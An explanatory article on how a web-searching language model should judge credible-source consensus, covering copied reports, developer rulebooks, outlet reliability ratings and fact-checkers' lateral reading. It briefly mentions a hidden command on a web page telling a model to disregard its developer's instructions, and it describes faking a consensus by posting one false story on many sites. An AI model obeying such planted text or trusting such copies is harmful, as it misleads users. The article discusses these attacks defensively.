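# How an AI model told to follow the consensus of credible sources should choose, count and weigh them

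## What the instruction asks a model to do

A large language model is a program that has learned to write answers to questions from a very large body of text. Many of these models can also search the web before they answer, and whoever deploys one needs a policy for how it should use the pages it finds. An obvious policy is to follow the consensus of credible sources, which means giving the answer that trustworthy outlets, experts or records agree on. Encyclopedia editors and fact-checkers follow roughly similar rules. The policy can be stated in one line, but applying it requires several decisions that the line does not settle.

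Suppose a user asks whether a country's finance minister has resigned, and the model's search returns eleven pages. One is a report from a wire service, a news agency such as Reuters, AP or AFP that sells its reports to other outlets. The agency's reporter writes that the minister resigned this morning and cites a senior ministry official. Eight more pages are newspaper copies of that report, some printed word for word under the agency's name and others rephrased by a staff writer. The remaining two pages come from tabloids, popular papers that favour sensational stories. Both deny that the minister has resigned, each quoting an unnamed friend.

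A model that counts pages gets nine to two in favour of the resignation. If it excludes the tabloids first, it gets nine to zero. If it traces where each page's information came from, it finds only one source on each side, an official and a friend, assuming both tabloids spoke to the same friend. All three procedures fit the phrase "consensus of credible sources".

The model must decide which sources are credible, how many independent reports remain once it removes the copies, and what to tell the user about any disagreement. In practice, these decisions affect each other. If only tabloids dispute a story and the model decides that tabloids don't count, the user never learns that anyone disputed it.

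### Reports, copies and origins

The eight newspapers have done nothing improper. A paper with no correspondent in a foreign capital covers it through syndication, which means republishing another outlet's report under license. As a result, the number of pages carrying a story is a poor guide to how much evidence there is for it.

A better guide is the number of origins. An origin is the witness, document, measurement or first report that a report's evidence for a particular claim comes from. Reports are independent when their evidence comes from different origins. The wire report and the eight newspaper pages count as one report because all their evidence about the resignation comes from the same official. A copied report repeats another report's evidence without checking it, even when the wording is changed, which makes the copy harder to spot.

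An outlet can have its own origin for one claim but not for another. Suppose one of the eight newspapers obtained the resignation letter. That paper now has its own origin for the claim that the minister resigned, even if it copied its paragraph about the minister's career from the agency. Suppose instead that the paper telephoned the same official and got the same answer. The call makes it unlikely that the agency misquoted anybody. But there is still only one origin, because both reports are wrong if the official was lying or misinformed.

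A source's credibility on a given kind of claim is how much its report should raise belief in such a claim. "Tabloid" describes a style, not accuracy, and a model that treats the label as proof of unreliability has judged the source without checking its record. A credible consensus is agreement among credible sources whose reports are independent. On the evidence so far, there is no such consensus about the minister in either direction.

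### Where each decision falls when a model searches

Models that answer from the news generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for documents and writes its answer from them. OpenAI (2025) describes the mechanism in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. The model sends a message to a tool, such as a program that fetches web pages. The software adds the tool's response to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This can repeat until the model ends its turn. A newspaper article therefore reaches the model as text in the same conversation as the user's question.

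For the finance minister, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The model turns the question into a search query. A search engine scores the pages in its index against the query and returns a ranked list. The score usually reflects how well a page's words or meaning match the query, and often how recent the page is or how popular the site.
2. The model, or the software around it, picks some of the results to open. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software often passes on excerpts in place of whole pages.
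3. The model processes the question, its instructions and the excerpts together.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

Search ranking determines much of which sources count before the model reads anything. A page ranked fiftieth gets left out whatever its merits, and a popular site isn't necessarily a credible one. Developers can also make the choice earlier, by controlling what the search engine covers. OpenAI did something like this for medicine in November 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, developers of healthcare applications can now have the company's models search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. Whoever chose the contents of that index made a large part of the credibility decision for the model. The same approach looks harder for breaking news, where the outlet with the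 best information may be a regional paper that nobody thought to include.

The count of independent reports depends on which documents the software selects as well as on how the model reads them. If the software opens the top five results and all five are copies of the wire report, the model receives neither the tabloids' denial nor any statement from the ministry. Software that drops near-identical pages before the reading starts would make room for other sources, though it would catch verbatim copies more easily than rewritten ones. The evidence of copying in the text may be slight, such as an agency credit at the foot of the page or the same quotation in two articles, and the credit is lost if the model receives an excerpt without the foot of the page. Because the loop repeats, the model can recover if it detects that everything rests on one official and searches again, this time for the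 resignation letter or a statement from the minister's office.

The last step is writing, when the model decides what to say about the disagreement. The earlier steps heavily constrain what it can say, because it cannot describe a dispute if the sources it selected represent only one side.

### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and both touch on sources. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", tells the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant views, particularly those backed by reliable sources, and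 "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality. But under a neighbouring section on honesty, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission.

The phrase about attention mentions two quantities, acceptance and evidential support, which differ in the resignation story. Nine of eleven pages accept that the minister has gone, so a model that goes by acceptance would mention the denial briefly or not at all. A model that goes by evidence would weigh an official's word against a friend's. The evidence probably still favours the official, who is better placed to know, but by much less than nine to two. OpenAI joined the two quantities with "and" and gave no rule for cases where they lead to different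 answers.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update on August 18, 2026 that clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to a common form of the minister question, "Why did the minister resign?", whose premise the sources dispute. A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty and transparency.

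The current edition keeps the objective default. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Honesty now includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

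In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the current edition, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, and tells the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information". The passage is about people's wishes rather than disputed facts, but it also helps a model decide what to tell a user who asked for the consensus. That user would presumably want to know that nine pages trace back to one official, and the model can mention this without overriding anyone's instruction.

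*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that governs the training of Anthropic's models, asks for calibrated belief, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, even where the result conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites. Suppose the finance ministry's press office flatly denies the resignation. Under this standard, the model should treat the denial as evidence from people who are well placed to know the truth and who may have reasons to delay telling it. It should not consider the question settled just because the denial came from a government body.

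The two companies' wordings are similar but treat consensus differently. Under Anthropic's, agreement among sources matters to the extent that it is evidence, while under OpenAI's 2025 wording, acceptance counts separately from evidence. Both sets of rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

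### What the rules leave undefined

OpenAI's 2025 section on objectivity does not define "reliable", specify whether acceptance by specialists, newspapers or the public matters, or address copied reports. Anthropic's standard leaves the model to work out which websites are unreliable. Neither company offers a method for counting the independent reports among eleven pages. Prediction markets that settle bets by credible reporting have to fill the same gaps.

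OpenAI is far more exact about conflicts between instructions. The 2025 Spec ranks them by authority: root rules, which nobody can override, then OpenAI's system messages, developers, users, weak defaults and finally "no authority". Web pages and other tool results have no authority, so if a tabloid's page contains a hidden command to disregard the developer's instructions, the model should ignore it. But the wire report has no authority either. Because the ranking only covers whom the model should obey, it doesn't help the model judge which of the two pages is more likely to be true.

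There are fair reasons to leave this open. A fixed list of reliable outlets would go out of date, and an outlet can be strong on one kind of claim and weak on another. Developers can also be more specific themselves, because OpenAI made the objectivity section a default that developers and users may change. A developer could add a list of outlets, for example, or a rule that syndicated copies count once.

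Most developers will probably write only the one line, so the model has to work out its purpose. Askell and colleagues advise reading a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and looking to the goal behind it. Here, it would be too literal to count pages, and too liberal to set the sources aside and report the model's own hunch because the developer supposedly wanted the truth. A developer who asks for the consensus of credible sources most likely wants accurate answers and is using agreement to get them. Agreement helps with that only when the sources could have disagreed. A newspaper that reprints an agency's text, for example, has not checked whether the minister resigned.

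### Why a developer would want deference, and what it costs

A model has reason to defer to credible sources rather than rely on its own judgement about recent events, because its training ended before they happened. To judge whether a minister has resigned, for example, it has only the reports and its general knowledge about ministers and newspapers.

Other reasons apply to older questions as well. Askell and colleagues give the general case for clear rules over discretion: rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make the model harder to manipulate. A rule of deference has most of these advantages. An auditor can compare the answer with the sources, and a persistent user cannot simply argue the model out of what the sources report. Another reason is political. OpenAI's *our approach to the model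 spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would end up adjudicating morality at a very broad level. That argument is about obedience, but a similar worry applies to facts, since a company whose model gives its own verdicts on disputed events becomes an arbiter of those events for everyone who uses it.

Askell and colleagues say that rules in general fail in situations nobody anticipated, and an instruction to defer to consensus has the same drawback. A deferring model also adopts whatever errors its sources share, and it lags behind good new evidence until the outlets catch up. These are among the reasons a model might sometimes depart from a consensus.

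Deference also gives only limited protection against manipulation, because it guards against the person in the conversation much more than against someone who controls some of the pages the model reads. If the model counts copies as separate reports, that person can create an apparent consensus by publishing the same false story on twenty sites. A model with more freedom to use its own judgement might notice that all twenty stories share a single unnamed source.

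Askell and colleagues also suspect that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can have broad effects on its character. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might generalise to caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. Similarly, a model that learns to cite nine newspapers for a claim, regardless of where they got it, might learn that citations are for avoiding blame. This is speculation and would need to be tested by experiment.

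A strict rule of deference does not let the model answer from its own opinion about the minister, but the model, or the people who built its search tools, must still do a good deal of judging of the sources. They have to decide that the wire service counts, that the eight newspapers add little to it, and whether the tabloids' friend is worth a sentence.

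## How news outlets are rated for reliability

A developer can give a model existing reliability ratings so that it doesn't have to judge every outlet from scratch. The model could then look up the wire service, the eight newspapers and the two tabloids in the resignation story before reading any of them. The best-known ratings measure quite different things, and none measures how many of an outlet's stories turned out to be true.

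### What goes into a rating

NewsGuard is an American company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* puts its coverage at more than 35,000 sources and lists AI companies among its customers. The score is the sum of nine criteria, each of which a site either passes or fails. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points:

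| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge, with conflicts of interest | 5 |
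| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst examines the site and asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site seems likely to fail. Editors and the company's two chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

NewsGuard's score is mostly a rating of process. Only the first criterion is directly about whether the content is false. A site that fails it will probably fail the second too, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a ground for the second. If the site passes everything else, it loses 40 points, scores 60 and is called "Credible with Exceptions". A site whose stories are all accurate loses 50 points and is called unreliable if it prints no corrections, mixes opinion into its news, hides its owner, doesn't label its advertising and names neither editors nor writers. Few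 real sites are likely to fit either description, since careless practices and false stories tend to go together.

Rating process is sensible because outsiders can observe it. Anyone can check whether a paper publishes corrections, whereas finding out how many of its stories are wrong would take an enormous amount of reporting. But process doesn't always match accuracy. To pass on corrections, a site generally has to publish at least one a year, which shows whether it admits mistakes but not how many it makes.

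Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website popular with researchers, gives more weight to an outlet's record of errors. MBFC counts 9,850 active sources in *About This Data*. Under its *Methodology*, failed fact checks from the past five years make up 40% of an outlet's factual reporting score, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. A reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories. However, the fact-check component is a plain count, so ten uncorrected failures earn the worst possible mark no matter how many stories the outlet published in those years.

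MBFC also publishes a credibility rating, which a model should probably ignore. An outlet can earn up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of political bias, two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. An outlet with six or more points is rated highly credible. A busy, long-established, politically neutral site with a "mixed" factual record therefore gets seven points and the top rating, while a small new site with a spotless factual record and a strong political leaning gets five points and only a medium rating.

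Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, object that MBFC's ratings are one person's opinions. They also object that MBFC releases only broad labels, with unexplained bands of unequal width, and that its measure of factuality includes a measure of bias. MBFC concedes part of this on its methodology page. Contractors and volunteers contribute research, but the primary editor has the final say, and MBFC does not claim that its ratings are perfectly objective.

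Ad Fontes Media rates outlets by scoring individual articles. In *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) explain that at least three analysts, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, score each article's reliability from 0 to 64. If their scores fall within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss their differences, and a second panel takes over if they still can't agree. A newspaper or website needs at least 15 scored articles for a full rating.

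The company's staff pick prominent articles to rate, not random ones, and the company gives extra weight to those scoring below 24, using a formula it keeps secret. An outlet's score is therefore deliberately harsher than its average story deserves. The scale also mixes accuracy with genre. Fact reporting scores from 48 to 64, analysis from 32 to 48 and opinion from 24 to 32, so a newspaper with many accurate, well-argued columns will score lower than a news agency that prints no columns.

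### Wikipedia's list and the Daily Mail

Editors of English Wikipedia instead rate outlets through public discussion. They hold one when the same outlet keeps coming up in disputes over articles, and an editor who took no part sums up the result according to the strength of the arguments. The outcomes go onto a list of "perennial sources", whose main grades are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. "Deprecated" means that editors should not normally cite the outlet at all.

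The best-known decision concerns the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. In February 2017 editors concluded that the paper was generally unreliable, citing poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and generally prohibited its use as a reference. A second discussion upheld the ban in 2019. In 2020 editors judged the *Mail on Sunday*, which has its own staff, separately and also found it generally unreliable. They allow exceptions, such as citing the *Mail* for facts about itself, and some editors accept its older reporting in historical articles. Editors added *The Sun*, another British tabloid, to the deprecated list in 2019.

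NewsGuard eventually reached a different verdict on the *Mail*. MediaPost's *500 Websites Improved Trust Practices Through Rating Process* records that NewsGuard first gave the paper a failing grade. After the *Mail*'s executives responded in January 2019, NewsGuard changed the grade to a pass and admitted that some of their objections were right, although the paper's journalism had not changed. So in early 2019 a model using NewsGuard would have accepted the *Mail* as basically credible, while one using Wikipedia's list would have refused to cite it.

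### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The sets included NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, and professional fact-checkers' scores for 60 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

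The researchers then combined all the sets except NewsGuard's, which they left out for licensing reasons, by finding the single dimension along which the ratings varied most. That dimension accounted for 68% of the variation. On the combined scale, Reuters scored 1.00, AFP 0.95, *The New York Times* 0.86 and the conspiracy site Infowars 0.05.

That is fairly good agreement about order. The raters agree much less about levels. NewsGuard treats 60 out of 100 as the line below which a site fails basic standards, and when Lin and colleagues applied the equivalent line to the other sets, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites fell below it but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers mostly rated poor sites. Even for the same site, though, the numbers can be far apart, as these scores from Lin and colleagues show, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

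| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Common Dreams is a left-wing news site. MBFC's score puts it near the mainstream newspapers, while the fact-checkers put it with the fabricators.

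The six sets are also not all independent. Iffy takes its list of unreliable sites largely from MBFC, so including both counts some of the same ratings twice. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the sets would remain in the combined score.

Ordinary readers are a more independent check, since most of them have never seen a rating. In two experiments, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how much they trusted 60 news sources, which were either mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites or sites that publish blatant falsehoods. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But when the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, all but one of the mainstream outlets were trusted more than every site in the other two groups, and these balanced trust ratings correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of eight professional fact-checkers.

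The 0.90 comes mostly from the lowest-rated sites. Nieman Lab reported that both groups gave very low marks to hyperpartisan and fake sites but disagreed much more over mainstream outlets. Crowd ratings can therefore help a model distinguish Infowars from Reuters, but they are less useful for choosing between two national newspapers.

The quality of crowd ratings also depends on who is asked. MIT News notes that Facebook had planned in 2018 to collect ratings only from readers who already knew an outlet. Pennycook and Rand found that excluding people unfamiliar with a source made the crowd's ratings much worse. This is probably because the people who know an obscure fake news site are often its fans, while everyone else reasonably distrusts a name they don't know.

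### Ratings from language models

A model may not need a table of ratings if it has picked up a sense of outlets' reputations in training. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1 for each. The models' scores correlated at 0.79 with each other on average, but at only 0.50 with expert ratings, taken from Lin and colleagues' combined scores.

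The gap between those two figures is a reason not to treat ratings from several models as several independent opinions. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, nine models are closer to one rater than to nine. They can also share specific errors. Five of the nine mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address differs only in its ending.

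Among each company's models, the larger ones more often declined to rate obscure sites, and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Declining seems better, at least if the software that uses the ratings doesn't treat a missing score as a bad one.

Seven of the nine models also rated left-leaning outlets more favourably than the experts did. Yang and Menczer measured this by subtracting the expert score from the model's score, so their method cannot detect any political tilt in the experts' own ratings. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the skew, and telling it to answer as an independent reduced or removed it and usually brought the scores a little closer to the experts'.

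Newer results look better but cover far fewer outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) tested three open models on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for a model that handles images as well as text, but with eight news brands the plausible range runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

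These figures may partly reflect ratings the models memorized in training. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for their ratings and found that one model named MBFC 88 times. If a model learned MBFC's ratings in training, its agreement with MBFC does not confirm them. The reference ratings are also weak. Yang and Menczer mistakenly describe MBFC as employing teams of professional fact-checkers, the kind of error that Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues criticize.

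Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with those of American voters. The models' ratings correlated weakly with those of Democrats (0.36 to 0.44) and not at all or slightly negatively with those of Republicans. These comparisons deserve some caution because the reported correlations are inconsistent. MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.77 with those of independents. If a model's ratings correlate with MBFC's at 0.80 or more on the same outlets, they must correlate with those of independents at 0.23 or more, but the reported figures are between −0.05 and 0.14. The researchers probably asked for ratings on a different scale for each comparison and got different answers. If so, a model's rating of an outlet depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

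### Why a rating is not a probability

*Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard's scores to study misinformation on social media, states that they measure the credibility of a source and not the accuracy of single articles. A score of 90 therefore does not mean that a story has a 90% chance of being true. Even a perfect measure of an outlet's accuracy would not give the probability for one story, because that also depends on how likely the event was to begin with (the base rate).

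Suppose an outlet reports nine in ten of a minister's real resignations, and falsely reports one on one in 2,000 days without a resignation. Its report is 1,800 times as probable if the minister has resigned as if not (0.9 divided by 0.0005, known as the likelihood ratio). On an ordinary day, when the chance of a resignation is perhaps one in 1,000, the report raises the probability to about 64%. During a scandal, when the chance is one in ten, the same report raises it to 99.5%.

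A single score also averages an outlet's reliability across subjects, though a tabloid with good football contacts may be much more reliable on player transfers than on a finance ministry. Wikipedia's editors therefore give some outlets several entries. Fox News, for instance, has one for politics and science and another for the rest of its news reporting.

Ratings also rest on a non-random sample of stories, because fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful and are spreading widely. A famous outlet therefore attracts far more checks than an obscure one. An outlet that no fact-checker has examined has no failed fact checks, so it gets a perfect mark on the largest component of MBFC's scale unless MBFC's own reviewer finds a problem.

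A site's rating reveals even less about a page's reliability when the page is copied from another source. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reproduce reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. A tabloid's low rating is nearly irrelevant to a wire report it has reprinted.

Ratings can also go out of date. *Friends as Sensors* cites earlier research that found NewsGuard's scores stable over time, but scores can be stable because outlets rarely change or because raters rarely recheck them. Ad Fontes has begun to retire article scores more than five years old, though a sale or a round of redundancies can change a newspaper much faster.

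Ratings are scarcest for the local papers of small countries, where a model may need them most. Ad Fontes did not begin regularly rating outlets that cover other countries' domestic news until March 2025, and by July 2026 it had rated a little over 140 of them. MBFC says its bias scale is still tailored mainly to American politics, and its credibility label depends partly on bias.

### The charge of political bias

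Right-leaning outlets tend to get lower scores. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found this in NewsGuard's ratings of sites that appeared in web searches, although scores for sites of every leaning ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. According to InfluenceWatch, right-of-centre critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and of bias against conservative outlets, which the company denies.

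The critics could be right even if every rater is honest. A rater has to decide which claims are false, and on contested subjects it will usually rely on official bodies, established scientists and large newspapers. An outlet whose readers distrust those institutions will contradict them more often and lose marks for it, even when the outlet is right. Several other criteria, such as having a corrections column, labelled opinion pages and a published list of staff, are easier for a large, old newspaper to meet than for a three-person website. If the raters all rely on the same institutions and criteria, they will agree with one another whether or not they are correct.

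Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues make a similar argument from the left. They hold that MBFC's ratings reflect what a ruling class regards as common sense, and that the idea of scoring media bias owes much to political campaigns against an adversarial press. Both sets of critics say that raters mistake what is familiar for what is accurate.

The dispute has reached the courts in the United States, where NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection regulator, in February 2026. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary hostile to the commission, traces the quarrel to Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that was unhappy with its score. NewsGuard objects to an FTC investigation and to the conditions the commission set when it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic. Advertisers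 use outlet ratings to decide where to advertise, and NewsGuard says the conditions keep the merged company from using its ratings.

In April the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states went further and took action against what the commission called collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies. By early October NewsGuard's case was before the federal appeals court in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had done to it. The case is about what a government agency may do to a rating company, so a ruling would not show whether the ratings are accurate.

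NewsGuard responds to accusations of bias by saying that its criteria are apolitical, and that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a corrections policy. It also publishes the reasons for its ratings and the rated outlets' comments. In a study summarised by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, the researcher Jula Lühring found that the sites missing from NewsGuard's database do not lean systematically to either side. Lühring attributes the low scores of right-leaning American sites to smaller partisan outlets that lack editorial practices and transparency. This is a good answer to the claim that NewsGuard applies its criteria unequally, but it does not address the claim that the criteria themselves favour one kind of outlet.

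The agreement data give some evidence that the ratings reflect more than liberal prejudice. In Pennycook and Rand's experiments, a crowd in which Republicans and Democrats had equal weight separated mainstream outlets from fake ones much as fact-checkers did. The fact-checkers in the comparison by Lin and colleagues also scored the progressive site Common Dreams below Fox News and Breitbart. The evidence is much weaker for well-known outlets. Across the 27 American outlets that Wenzel Neves and colleagues studied, MBFC's credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and at −0.47 with Republicans', although the second figure was not statistically significant.

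Agreement among raters cannot show whether a gap in ratings reflects a real difference in accuracy or a bias the raters share. A better test would draw stories at random from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, remove the outlets' names, have a politically mixed panel check the facts, and compare the error rates with the ratings. Ad Fontes has a mixed panel, but it chooses articles by prominence. Until someone runs such a test on a large scale, it seems reasonable to trust the ratings on the difference between Reuters and Infowars, but to put little weight on a ten-point gap between two national newspapers.

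### A usable design

A developer can get most of the benefit from three tiers (usually reliable, mixed and usually unreliable) and a fourth label for unrated outlets. Finer scores suggest a precision that the ratings lack. Ad Fontes' own analysts typically differ by about three points on the same article, and one failed criterion can lower a site's NewsGuard score by 22 points. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains that the company moved the other way, replacing its red and green marks, which divided sites at 60, with exact scores. Sites scoring 59 and 60 therefore no longer get opposite colours, but a middle tier also deals with that problem if it is wide enough to include the borderline cases.

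The tiers should draw on at least two raters that use different methods, such as NewsGuard, which assesses an outlet's process, and Ad Fontes, which assesses the content of its articles. The developer has to set the tier boundaries separately for each rater, because the same cutoff of 60 divides their lists so differently. When two raters put an outlet in different tiers, "mixed" is a fair summary, and the disagreement should be visible to the model. MBFC and Iffy together count as one rater, and any number of language models probably do too. Licences may limit what the developer can show to users. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of its scores as examples.

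The "unrated" label needs the most care, because software tends to replace a missing rating with a number. Lin and colleagues had to do this with Iffy, which lists only unreliable sites, so they gave every listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got a perfect 1.00, although the fact-checkers had scored it at 0.00 and MBFC at 0.11. Treating unknown outlets as bad ones would also be a mistake, because it would exclude most of the world's local press. Wikipedia's list handles missing outlets better, since an outlet's absence means only that editors have not repeatedly argued about it.

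Each entry should carry a date and any exceptions by subject, and the model should look for better evidence before discarding a page from a low-tier outlet. In the resignation story, the wire service would be in the top tier and the two tabloids perhaps in the lowest. The tabloids' denial would count for less, but it would still show the model that somebody had denied the story. If the newspaper that obtained the resignation letter were an unrated regional paper, the model should look at the letter itself.

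## How fact-checkers trace a claim to its origin

Fact-checkers would rather read the minister's resignation letter than any number of articles about it. They work with the same material as a model that searches the web, which is mostly pages by strangers repeating one another. Applied to the resignation story, their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. State the exact claim. "The minister has resigned" is different from "the minister has offered to resign". If the prime minister has not yet accepted an offer, the official and the tabloids' friend may both be telling the truth as they see it.
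2. Leave the page and find out what other people say about its publisher. This is called lateral reading.
3. Follow the attributions upstream. The newspaper credits the agency, and the agency credits a senior ministry official.
4. Look for the document, recording or witness at the end of the trail, such as the letter or a video of the announcement.
5. Ask whether that source was in a position to know. An official in the minister's private office probably was, while one from another department may have picked up a rumour. A friend who spoke to the minister that morning could be better placed than either.
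6. Seek a second origin, meaning someone who knows about the resignation without having heard it from the first source. The prime minister's office would do, if the letter arrived there.
7. Look for corrections. An agency may withdraw a report within the hour while newspapers leave their copies of it online.

A checker can often stop early. If the ministry publishes a signed letter, nobody needs to work out how much the official knew.

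### Lateral reading

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Participants thought aloud and could search the web freely.

In one task, the fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying on two medical sites. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional body in its field, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its site looks official, and its article had an abstract and references. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't say which was more reliable, and 60% of the students chose the College.

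Another task used minimumwage.com, which carried an article warning that higher wages would raise food prices. The site names the Employment Policies Institute as its parent. Neither site discloses that Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created the institute. All the fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians and ten students also did so, but took about twice as long.

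Wineburg and McGrew also scored the quality of each group's conclusions:

| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the College's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Assess the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find who is behind minimumwage.com (before a hint) | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find who paid for a lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers did better largely because they left the site sooner. On average they spent 32 seconds on the College's first page before looking elsewhere, while nine of the students never left the site. Seven historians commented on the article's references, generally as a reason to trust it. But a publisher has much more control over its own references, logo and "About" page than over what others write about it.

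In the lawsuit task, participants had to find out who paid the legal bill for nine California schoolchildren who had sued over teacher tenure. The students found the name fastest, but many took it from a partisan site and stopped there. The fact-checkers read down the list of search results before opening anything, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and then confirmed the name in a second source. One historian went straight to the court filing and spent nearly three minutes on it, but it didn't contain the funder's name.

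The study is small, and the researchers picked sites whose appearance was misleading, so close reading was bound to work badly. The gap would probably be narrower on ordinary sites. On the lawsuit task, the researchers also gave top marks for confirming the answer in a well-established outlet, which fact-checkers do as part of their job.

Still, the method suits a model that encounters an outlet with no reliability rating, because the model can search for what others have written about the outlet. It needs to word the query carefully. One historian searched for the name of the minimum wage site and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Lateral reading also identifies only who is behind a page and what they want, not whether a particular claim is true, so a restaurant lobby could still be right about food prices.

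### Who says that it happened

Attributions are easy to lose on the way upstream. Compare three sentences:

- The minister resigned.
- A ministry official says the minister resigned.
- The agency reports that a ministry official says the minister resigned.

The agency's page makes it almost certain that the agency reported the official's statement, since anyone can open the page and check. It is good evidence that the official made the statement, because agencies seldom make up sources. It is weaker evidence that the minister resigned, because that also requires the official to be honest and well informed. A model that answers "The minister resigned" and links to the page presents the resignation as fact without telling the user that the agency was reporting an official's claim.

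Keeping the attribution also shows where the disagreement lies. An official says the minister resigned and a friend says otherwise, but the agency and the tabloids may have reported both people accurately.

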